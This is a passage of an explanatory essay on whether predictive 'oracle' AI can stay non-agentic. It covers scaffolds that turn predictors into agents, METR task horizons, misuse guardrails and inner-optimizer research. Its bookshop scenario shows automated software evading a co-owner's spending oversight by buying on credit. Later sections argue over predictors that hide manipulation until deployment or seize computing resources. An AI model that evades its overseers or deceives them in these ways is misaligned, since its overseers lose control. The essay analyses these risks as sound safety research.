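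Suppose the hospital has a policy of refusing any instruction that involves buying computers. An agent trying to get more computers would look for another way, perhaps by having the hospital rent them under a different name. An oracle that had only judged whether a treatment works would give the same answer regardless of the policy. If the plan goes wrong halfway through, the doctors can stop, and the plan they have already printed won't change in response.

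MacDermott finds written plans much less worrying than a scaffold that feeds the results of each answer back to the oracle. He thinks such a loop could easily produce dangerous agency, in the same way as training a system with rewards for long-term results.

His argument is strongest when an oracle judges plans that somebody else has proposed, and weaker when the system searches for plans itself. If a scaffold has a predictor score a million plans and prints the one most likely to succeed, it has selected that output for its predicted outcome. The winning plan may succeed partly because it would get around the hospital's policy. The search will find such a plan if one scores highest, even when the predictor scores every plan honestly and has no preference among them.

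Some answers can also act without people. A critic of part of MacDermott's argument gave the example of asking an oracle what code to put into a robot, and then installing it. The code is a written answer, but once running it can respond to people who try to interfere. This is the kind of plan Soares worried about, one with a reasoner inside it. Screening the code before installing it would be much more important than screening a list of instructions for doctors, who can notice a problem along the way.

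### From winning at chess to curing cancer

In the comments on Arnold and Wentworth's dialogue, Ngo suggested replacing "cure cancer" with another task throughout the argument and checking whether it still sounds right. The tasks he listed ranged from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy.

The argument clearly fails for chess, because programs beat grandmasters without gathering resources or harming anybody. Ngo thought it very likely failed for writing a Shakespeare-level poem, and guessed that it failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to suppose that it worked for taking over the galaxy. He was more interested in the cases in between, including curing cancer, founding a billion-dollar company and solving the alignment problem. Supporters of the argument have to explain why it applies to curing cancer when it doesn't apply to chess.

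Several commenters answered that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how much it involves the outside world. Chess is isolated from the world, and programmers can describe the whole game to the computer. Running a company in a competitive industry means outwitting other people, and one commenter thought a system that could do this would need little more ability to outwit humans in general. Ngo found this reasonable but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty instead of at half or ten times that level.

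Others said that even chess is unsafe with a powerful enough system, which might drug the grandmaster to make sure it wins. Ngo agreed, but said he was asking about the first AI able to do each task. Evolution selected humans strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for doing mathematics. He therefore expected that AI could beat people at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic than they are.

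### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

AI has since completed one of the tasks on Ngo's list. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's AI system, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out.

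Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to improve its chances, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude proved the hypothesis without doing anything like this. Ngo's guess therefore looks right for this task, because the first AI able to do it did not have to seize resources.

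*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* magazine account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, so Claude wasn't working like an oracle that receives a question and prints an answer. The successful work involved much more guidance than an earlier attempt, which Anthropic had described in August. In that attempt, staff asked Claude to prove the hypothesis itself. It couldn't, but it found a new related result.

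*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which describes a real collaboration. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that had worked on a simpler problem, and he steered Claude to the right setting for them. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. The announcement's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

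The announcement is mostly about the mathematics, so it's not entirely clear how independently Claude worked. But the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, so someone, or some program, must have fed the checker's error messages back to Claude many times. Claude and the checker together would then be an agent in a limited sense, since the loop kept whatever code passed. This process was also closer to the last of Soares's four possibilities, consulting the system at every step, than to a complete answer written in advance.

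The proof doesn't show that a system without agency could have done the same, because Claude is not a pure predictor and nobody has repeated the work with one. It is also unclear how much of the result came from the AI alone. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in directing AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but suspected some of both.

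The case is more informative about screening. When Alpöge released the proof, nobody had read it all or understood it, and he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it. By Shah's standard, this answer is worrying because it is far too complicated for people to see what is going on inside. Yet mathematicians knew within about a day that it was correct. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed Lean's checks, and that a second, independently written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on. A human-readable guide was still incomplete and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

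The checking worked because people only had to understand the statement of the theorem and trust a small program. It was also safe to check a wrong proof, since the program would only have rejected it. Plans for curing cancer have neither advantage. No program can certify that 17 million lines of medical instructions are harmless, because "harmless" has no precise definition, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, and the instructions' effects depend on how bodies and institutions react. People could learn about a plan's effects by trying it, but trying a bad enough plan would itself cause a disaster.

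Yudkowsky drew a more alarming lesson from the proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should generalize to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, AI will first give excellent answers in the fields where people can check them, and people may then be tempted to trust the same systems with plans they can't check.

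## What happens when people turn an oracle into an agent?

An oracle becomes part of an agent when people repeatedly ask it what to do next to reach a goal, carry out its answer and tell it what happened. Even if nobody retrains the oracle and every answer is honest, the combined system can pursue the goal persistently and find ways around obstacles, which is the behaviour people build oracles to avoid.

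### Running a bookshop with a predictor

Suppose the owner of a small bookshop wants to make £2,000 in profit this month. She has a predictor that estimates probabilities, keeps no memory between questions and has no preference about what happens to the shop. She asks how likely she is to reach her target if she cuts prices, if she opens on Sundays, and if she orders fifty copies of a novel that has just won a prize. It returns 35%, 41% and 48%, so she orders the novel.

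The distributor has sold out. She writes this in a notebook and asks again, copying her notes into the question. Ordering from a second distributor now gets 46%, so she orders from it. The predictor has no memory of Monday, so it can't have been persisting in an effort to get the novel. The shop got past the setback because she kept asking about the same target and described what had changed.

After a month she pays a programmer to automate the routine. Every hour, the software generates twenty possible actions with a language model, scores them with the predictor, carries out the highest-scoring one and records the result.

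| What the agent needs | When the owner does it by hand | After she automates it |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | The target in her question | A line of text that the software adds to every question |
| Memory | Her notebook | A file |
| A way of choosing | Her judgement, helped by the scores | A rule that takes the highest score |
| The power to act | Her phone and her wallet | The shop's email and bank accounts |
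| Knowledge of what will work | The predictor | The predictor |

The predictor supplies only the last row of the table. Memory is easy to add from outside, which weakens the hope *alignment* researchers sometimes have of keeping a system safe by giving it none. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, notes that even if a model can read only a little text at a time, the software around it can help it complete a long task by summarizing progress.

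Automation also removes the owner's judgement. Suppose her sister co-owns the shop, checks the bank account every Friday and has promised to switch the software off if it spends more than £500 in a week. In the predictor's best estimates, a £600 order has a 40% chance of leading to the target, because the sister would probably see it and intervene, while buying the same books on credit has a 55% chance, because the purchase won't show up in the account until next month. The software picks the option with the higher chance and so evades the sister's supervision. This is instrumental convergence, even though the predictor has no goal of keeping the software running.

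### What the Scientist AI's designers say about conversion

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn their non-agentic system into an agent, "intentionally or inadvertently". The user could do this by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having a scaffold carry out the answers. Feeding in new observations could also give the combined system situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own place in the world.

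The wording of the question affects which goals the agent pursues. If the bookseller asks what a brilliant manager would do next, she gets an imitation of that manager, including any goals the manager would have. If she instead asks how likely each action is to bring in £2,000, the goal is the one she wrote into the question.

Bengio now wants to build agents himself by asking questions of the second kind. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the world was demanding agents, and that he should have explained better how a predictor without goals fits in. Once an honest predictor exists, he said, people can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to decide what to do. The bookshop's software might also query the predictor about how likely the sister would be to object if she knew everything,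 and drop any option she would probably reject. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a system, in which a scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, while the predictor forecasts the consequences.

Bengio believes such an agent can have the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor. The formal argument he and his colleagues published in July 2026 doesn't show this, because it explicitly excludes misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds. Knowing that the predictor had no hidden goals would still be useful, because if the shop's software did something alarming, the owner could look for the cause in code and questions that people can read.

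### Is the agent the model, or the model together with its use?

When the proposal by Bengio and colleagues appeared on an online forum, one commenter wrote that anybody who planned to act on the system's advice in any way had an agent. Another objected that training determines whether a model is an agent, not what people do with its outputs. A third suggested that "the model + the way it is used" might be an agent even if the model alone isn't, and compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Some philosophers argue that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

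MacDermott's test from the previous section flags systems whose outputs depend on how people will try to stop them. The bookshop's predictor passes because it doesn't choose its estimates to get past the sister. The automated shop fails because its software buys on credit exactly when she would block a normal purchase. It therefore makes sense to call the whole shop an agent and the predictor a part of it.

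The distinction matters most when somebody wants to shut the agent down. If the only goal is in the scaffold, deleting one line of text removes it, and the same predictor can go back to answering questions. If the model has its own goal, that goal may persist when the model is used for something else. But in either case, the sister won't manage to stop the agent's actions while the bookshop's loop is running.

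A critic in the forum discussion thought the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. Developers could train an AI only to classify chess moves by quality. If somebody then labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", it plays chess, even though the model hasn't changed.

A defender of the approach answered that agency comes in degrees and depends heavily on training. At one extreme, developers might train a system that takes many actions per second, using a company's share price over several years as the training signal. A competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. At the other extreme, the training signal depends directly on the system's outputs, not on their effects. The defender admitted that a bit of scaffolding might turn such a system into an agent, "but if you have the choice not to, that's an importantly different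 situation".

The critic agreed that people can choose to create agents but was "not totally sure you can easily choose not to". In the critic's view, people can easily build an agent by accident once an oracle's outputs have any consistent way of affecting the world, even without a feedback loop.

This claim seems too strong as stated. Many drivers reliably follow their navigation apps, but that alone doesn't mean the apps choose routes for their effect on the city. Something has to select outputs according to what they cause, but this can happen without anyone intending it. If a thousand bookshops subscribe to the same AI adviser and its maker keeps whichever version gets the most renewals, the maker is selecting advice for its effects on the bookshops.

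The critic's claim is more convincing as a claim about organizations. The bookseller asked for advice, kept notes, got tired of copying them out, and then got tired of placing the orders. Each step saved her some work and looked harmless, and she never decided to build an agent. A large company could go through the same steps with a different employee responsible for each.

Another commenter raised a problem with comparing training methods one at a time. If agency is useful, a system trained without it may need more computing power to become equally good at a task such as curing cancer, and that extra computing power might make hidden agency more likely. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect, and the commenter thought finding out might take experiments.

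### Why agents tend to beat tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will prefer agents because agents are more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument depends on the time that people take. Suppose a person's part of a job takes up a share h of the total time, and the AI's part becomes s times faster. The whole job then becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

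times faster. If the person takes half the time and the AI becomes 100 times faster, the job speeds up by a factor of only 1.98. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the speed. Removing the person would let the job run 100 times faster, as long as the AI's work didn't need correcting. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for human approval can't compete.

People may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. According to Branwen, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the humans' contribution shrank to preparing openings.

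The argument about intelligence begins with a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to only answer questions. It does better whenever acting helps, and acting often helps because it provides better information. Suppose the bookseller wants to know which of ten window displays sells the most books. She could give each display the same number of days, or she could drop the poor ones early and spend the remaining days comparing the best. The second, adaptive test usually needs less data. Branwen gives many examples of AI systems that benefit from choosing what to look at, what to train on or how long to compute.

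The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, as Branwen concedes, and it compares performance without accounting for risk. A predictor can also recommend dropping a display, as Karnofsky's tool would, though this means waiting for somebody to do it. Many of Branwen's examples are also harmless. A program that chooses which pictures to train on is much less dangerous than one that runs a company. Even trading programs, which are among the most autonomous software in use, can make only a narrow range of trades.

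Some critics also reply that AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict huge fixed datasets, with agency as a thin layer on top. If so, developers could build a capable oracle without making it an agent, but turning it into one would take little extra work.

An oracle may even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan will look for the most effective use of its owner's resources, including the AI itself. If the bookseller had asked how to raise her profits, "let the software place the orders" might have scored well from the beginning.

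The business motive is simpler. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Bengio similarly told Wiblin that he thought the leading companies could afford to try his approach, but that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing one.

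### From hobby projects to commercial agents

People began turning predictors into agents almost as soon as good predictors existed. Within weeks of OpenAI opening access to its GPT-3 language model in June 2020, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, programs that asked a language model for the next step towards a user's goal, carried it out where they could and put the result into the next prompt. The programs attracted a lot of interest but often got stuck repeating themselves. In 2025, a commenter on Bengio's proposal wrote that scaffolding produced only bad agents, "but it at least sorta works".

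Agents have improved quickly since then. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents by combining a model with a scaffold that gives it tools and manages the loop. METR then estimates the agent's "50% time horizon", the length of task it should complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone.

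*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By 2026 the best measured horizons had passed ten hours, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times as long as o3's 110 minutes, although METR changed its tasks in between.

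These are mostly software tasks, which suit agents unusually well. Developers can copy a programming environment thousands of times, reset it after a mistake and check the results automatically, which they can't do with a business such as a bookshop.

Agents do worse at work that is harder to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below" a year before. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

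*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolating METR's trend at an 80% success rate gives task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google found. This is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of an ordinary employee's job. But companies can start using agents before those agents are able to replace an employee. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

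This record shows that people want agents and can build them. It is weaker evidence about how well a pure predictor would act inside a scaffold, because the commercial agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress in coding and mathematics. The hobby projects of 2023 used models with much less training for acting in a loop, and they were poor agents. A far better predictor might make a good agent with the same simple scaffold, but nobody has tested this with anything like the Scientist AI.

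### The planning overhang

Some people worry that excellent predictors would make later agents more dangerous. They call this a planning overhang, by analogy with a "hardware overhang", in which fast computers already exist when somebody invents the software to exploit them.

In this argument, if the first AI systems with real goals of their own had to do their own planning, they would start out like a person with little influence and a poor grasp of the world. People would have time to notice the problem and respond. But if expert forecasting and planning systems were already available, the new agents could ask them for help. People would gain less from the same systems, because people can already plan at a human level.

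One proposal is that researchers should hurry to build agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that the first agents are weak. By the same reasoning, some safety research could backfire, because if researchers use a better understanding of language models to make them better planners, future agents will plan better too.

The overhang stays small if people promptly convert each new predictor into an agent, as they have since 2020, because agents then stay close behind predictors. It grows if a restriction on agents holds for years while predictors improve. If task length doubled every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years, so the first agents after the restriction failed might handle tasks about a thousand times as long as the last agents before it began. That figure is probably much too high, since some of the recent growth came from training models to act, which the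 restriction would have stopped. But the overhang would still plausibly grow, so a temporary restriction could leave a more dangerous situation when it ended than when it began.

Hurrying to build agents is still a questionable response, because it means taking a risk now to avoid one that depends on a restriction failing later. In the meantime, people could put good predictors to use, for example as guardrails or in safety research.

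### Truthful answers to malicious questions

A person who wants to hurt others doesn't need an agent. If they ask an oracle how to make a poison and it answers correctly, they can supply the goal, the planning and the action themselves. Bengio and colleagues list possible misuses of their system that include designing biological weapons and explosives, and tailoring propaganda to sway elections or suppress political opposition.

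The oracle's honesty makes this problem worse, because false instructions wouldn't work. Limiting the oracle to probabilities helps less than it might seem to, because someone with a list of possible methods could ask how likely each one is to succeed, change the best one slightly and ask again, and avoid much of the trial and error.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would withhold answers that are too likely to lead to harm. But a pharmacist and a poisoner may ask the same question, and the correct answer is the same for both. Suppose one in a million people who ask it intends to kill and would succeed only with the answer. On average, each answer would cause a millionth of a death if that person could kill one person, but one death if they could kill a million. So the guardrail has to account for how bad the harm could be as well as how likely it is. It also has to assess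 questions together, because a user can split a dangerous question into several that seem harmless.

Researchers have measured how much AI helps people with such tasks by comparing those who have a model with those who have only the internet. In a 2024 study by OpenAI, 100 biologists and biology students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of ten higher on accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In 2025 Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those without it.

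People with a good written plan may still fail in the laboratory. In a trial by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks by hand. AI models made no detectable difference to the final result. About 5% of the novices with models completed the core series, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. All of these studies used models much weaker than today's, so they can't rule out that current models would help novices more.

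Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than AI escaping human control by accident. One reason is that he thinks he sees a way to prevent such an escape. His guarantees cover what an AI does "of its own accord", and he said they don't stop bad people from using it.

### What would a restriction have to cover?

A restriction that applies only to how developers train models would not cover most of this. The bookshop's predictor could satisfy LawZero's rule on consequence-invariant training even while the software around it was deceiving the sister. A restriction would have to cover the whole system, including the scaffold and the accounts it can use.

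Banning the loop would go too far. A scientist who asks an oracle which experiment to run, runs it, reports the result and asks again is using the same loop as the bookseller, and speeding up science is one of the three main uses that Bengio's team proposes for its system. The rules would have to distinguish between loops by how much money they can spend, which tools they can use, how long they can run and which steps need a person's approval. Requiring approval would slow an agent down, which by Branwen's argument gives every user a reason to remove the requirement.

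A company that runs the model on its own computers can partly enforce rules against turning it into an agent. It can refuse certain questions, look for long series of questions aimed at one goal, and close suspicious accounts. Determined users can get around these measures by spreading their questions over several accounts or copying the answers into other software by hand, but this takes more time.

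These safeguards don't work once anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a person needs to run the model independently. The guardrail is separate software, so a user can leave it out. The user can also add any scaffold, or train the model further by rewarding it for results. Outsiders can turn these models into agents, as METR has done to test several of them, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

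For very capable predictors, then, the important decision is whether to release them at all, and developers would also have to protect the weights from theft. After a release, governments could still control some of what a user needs to do serious harm, such as dangerous biological materials or very large amounts of computing power. Those controls would do little against propaganda or fraud, which require neither.

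Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures can't handle these risks alone and call for laws and international treaties. Bengio suggested to Wiblin that countries, perhaps only democracies at first, agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate other countries. He also wants many parties to share control of the most powerful AI. Sharing control is hard to combine with keeping the weights secret, because whoever guards the only copies of a very capable predictor can also turn it into an agent, and nobody else would have one to compare it with.

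## Can training for prediction produce a system with its own goals?

Training for prediction, even consequence-invariant training, might produce a system with its own goals, because training checks a network's answers but not how it reaches them. Researchers have found look-ahead and short-range planning inside some networks, but none of the studies described below found a network aiming at anything beyond its game or its own text. People disagree about how likely training is to produce such a network.

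### What is an inner optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network for ones with a low error. If the trained network also runs such a search, it is an inner optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

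The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues think that networks that classify images generally don't search either. Training has optimized them to make few errors, and they just apply the resulting rules.

Evolution produced plants, which mostly follow rules that it selected, and humans, who make plans. Humans can use this ability for purposes that evolution never favoured, such as when they decide not to have children. An optimizer can therefore produce another optimizer with a different objective, but this analogy doesn't show how often training a neural network would do so.

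### From prediction to search

Suppose developers train a network to predict which route an experienced taxi driver will take between any two junctions in a city. If the city has 10,000 junctions, there are about 100 million pairs, far too many for a small network to memorize. But experienced drivers mostly take quick routes, and a program that finds the quickest route on a map can be a few dozen lines long. A network that learned such a program could predict routes for pairs of junctions absent from its training data.

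Accurate prediction requires a good model of whatever produced the data, and much of the data comes from people who plan. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network able to reason about other people's planning could probably use the same mechanisms to plan. Training also tends to favour compact solutions, and search is a compact way to get good answers in many different situations.

They use a simple formula to show when a search would be worthwhile. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates that remain. Training has P bits to spend on a task that comes in N varieties, each needing a completely different approach. Building an internal search worth x bits costs f(x). Training must spread whatever is left over all N varieties, while the search can devote all x bits to the variety that actually comes up. Each variety therefore gets

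(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and, for illustration, that building an x-bit search takes x² bits. The best value of x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, where the search uses all 10,000 bits.

| Varieties of the task (N) | Bits per variety with no search | Best size of search (x) | Bits per variety with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

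An oracle that has to answer questions about everything might gain a lot from search, while a network that only predicts tides would gain very little. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications, including the assumption that each kind of task needs a completely distinct approach. Real subjects overlap, so a rule that helps with chemistry may also help with medicine, which makes stored rules more useful than the model implies.

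Other features of training can work against search. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network in small steps, so it will produce a search process only if partial versions of that process already improve the answers. A limit on computation per answer also favours stored rules, because searching takes time. Letting a network save intermediate results favours search. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers understood these conditions very poorly.

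The last step of the argument is that the search's objective may differ from what the designers intended. Training checks only the results of the search, so the objective has to match their intention only in the situations that training covers. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It would score the same whether it had learned to look for doors or for red things. If it later enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

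The taxi network could go wrong in a similar way. If all its records come from quiet nights, when the shortest route is usually the fastest, its internal search might minimize distance even though the drivers care about time. It would then make bad predictions at rush hour.

This network would be an inner optimizer with an objective that nobody chose, but it wouldn't be dangerous, because its objective ranks routes on a map. The search doesn't take into account whether an answer will persuade drivers to change their route, or whether more computers would help. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to search through its possible answers or other actions and rank them by their effects on the world. The argument from compactness gives some reason to expect searches inside predictors, but much less reason to expect searches of that kind. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system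 enough structure for coherent objectives, but say it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a good place to look for search inside a network, because programmers already know how to write a search for chess. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with ordinary search software. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network examines a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Its developers trained it by supervised learning on records of an earlier version's searches, so it is a predictor of an optimizer's choices.

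The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. They then replaced the network's internal activity at one square with the activity from a slightly altered position. The most revealing square was the one where the player's next move would land after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to only about 37%.

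They also trained a simple program to read the player's following move from the network's internal activity. It correctly identified the piece's destination square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random settings. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead on difficult puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the chess network compares several lines of play, which is closer to what people usually mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers alternative sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This ability varied a lot between positions.

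Even when the network finds the winning move by looking ahead, it sometimes plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer would have chosen. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer selected the winning move but the network played another. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. In 97% of the cases, the network's estimate of who was winning was more favorable to it after the discarded move than after the one it played. The later layers shifted the choice toward safer moves, and when the researchers counteracted this shift, the network solved about 72% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

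So the chess network probably contains some search, and the search has an objective of a sort, which is to find strong moves. But the network doesn't follow that objective very consistently, since its general tendency toward safe play can lead it to pass up a forced win. The objective is also unsurprising, because the network learned by copying a system that searched for winning moves. The experiments tested only chess positions, so they provide no evidence of a goal outside the game.

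Bush and colleagues (2025) found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The networks were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for solving puzzles. Because this training made them agents within the game, the result is weaker evidence about what training for prediction would produce.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models are closer to the general-purpose predictors that people want to use as oracles. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes and extends work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found an internal representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model reached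 the word. When they changed such representations, the model changed both the last word of the line and the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen argue that finding a representation of a future word inside a model isn't enough to show planning. If a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a researcher could probably read later numbers from its internal activity, even though the model doesn't need a plan to print them. Hanna and Ameisen also require the representation to cause the model to produce the word later, which they call forward planning, and to choose earlier words that make the later one fit, which they call backward planning.

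A simple test of whether a model plans ahead is to have it complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs to represent "accountant" already. Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and found that the version with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, so the model was using them.

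The larger Qwen-3 models showed much less planning in couplets. They rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of models and, at the end of the first line, could read the coming rhyme in all of them. Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, relied on that information. The others kept drawing on the word they had to rhyme with. However, another 2026 paper, *What's the plan?*, reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The results seem to depend heavily on the model and on how researchers test for planning.

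Training on text alone would reward some planning of this kind. Poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can better predict the words before it. But Claude and the main Qwen-3 models in these experiments had also been trained to follow instructions, so the experiments can't show how much of the planning comes from training for prediction.

A model that plans a rhyme has a goal in a very weak sense. The goal is to reach a particular word, and it lasts for about a line. These experiments don't show the model scoring many alternative lines against each other or choosing a word for its effect on the reader.

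### Does good prediction require choosing what to think about?

Another argument for expecting goals in a predictor starts from its limited computing power. To predict well, it has to select which parts of a question to work on, which calculations to do first and when to stop. The taxi network might skip suburbs far from the route and use most of its computation on a complicated city centre. Training shapes many small choices like these so that they lead to accurate answers.

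Some people argue that a predictor becomes general by getting better at using whatever helps it predict, and that a very capable one would extend this to the outside world. If it understood that it was a program running on a computer, it could recognize that breaking into other computers would give it more computing time, or that misleading its operators would make later questions easier. It would then do these things to improve its predictions.

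The argument is weakest where it moves from choosing calculations to choosing actions. A network can learn that a calculation usually helps without representing its other effects. To take over a computer, it would have to consider a completely different set of options, which it never practiced doing in training. Defenders of the argument offer it as a reasonable default assumption, not a proof.

Critics reply that training would remove a tendency to sacrifice accuracy for later gain. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and some part of the predictor raises the answer to 70% because this would make future questions easier. The expected squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.25. If the predictor is learning from fixed records, its answers don't affect future questions. Nothing offsets the extra 0.01, so gradient descent weakens the part responsible.

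A sufficiently clever predictor could avoid this correction by answering honestly during training and manipulating people only after deployment. Training wouldn't rule it out, because its training error would be the same as an honest predictor's. But the critics point out that this is also true of a predictor that works perfectly in training and crashes on its first day of use. A design's ability to pass every test isn't a reason to expect training to produce it.

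The critics also think gradual training makes the deceptive predictor hard to reach. Before a network could recognize training perfectly, it would presumably recognize it imperfectly. If it wrongly concluded once in a thousand questions that it was already deployed, and shifted its answer by ten percentage points, this would add an average of 0.00001 to its error. This tiny increase would still push training consistently in one direction. Dropping the plan to influence the world would fix the error, and that looks simpler than learning to hide the plan better.

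This reply is convincing about planning that develops slowly and sometimes makes predictions less accurate. It is weaker if the predictor first becomes good at planning for another reason, such as modelling people, and the planning affects its own answers only in situations that never occur in training, because training would then have no errors to correct. Nobody knows which of these is more likely when a very capable predictor is trained by gradient descent.

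### How far does the training signal reach?

In the forum discussion of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, Matt MacDermott said that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent as it depends more on outcomes, measures them over longer periods, connects the system more tightly to the world, and leaves more of the world between the system's outputs and those outcomes. Writing software falls between the two extremes from that discussion.

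| What developers train the system to do | What earns a good score | What lies between the output and the score |
|---|---|---|
| Run a company for years | A high share price | Employees, customers, competitors and markets |
| Write software | Code that passes its tests | A computer that runs the code |
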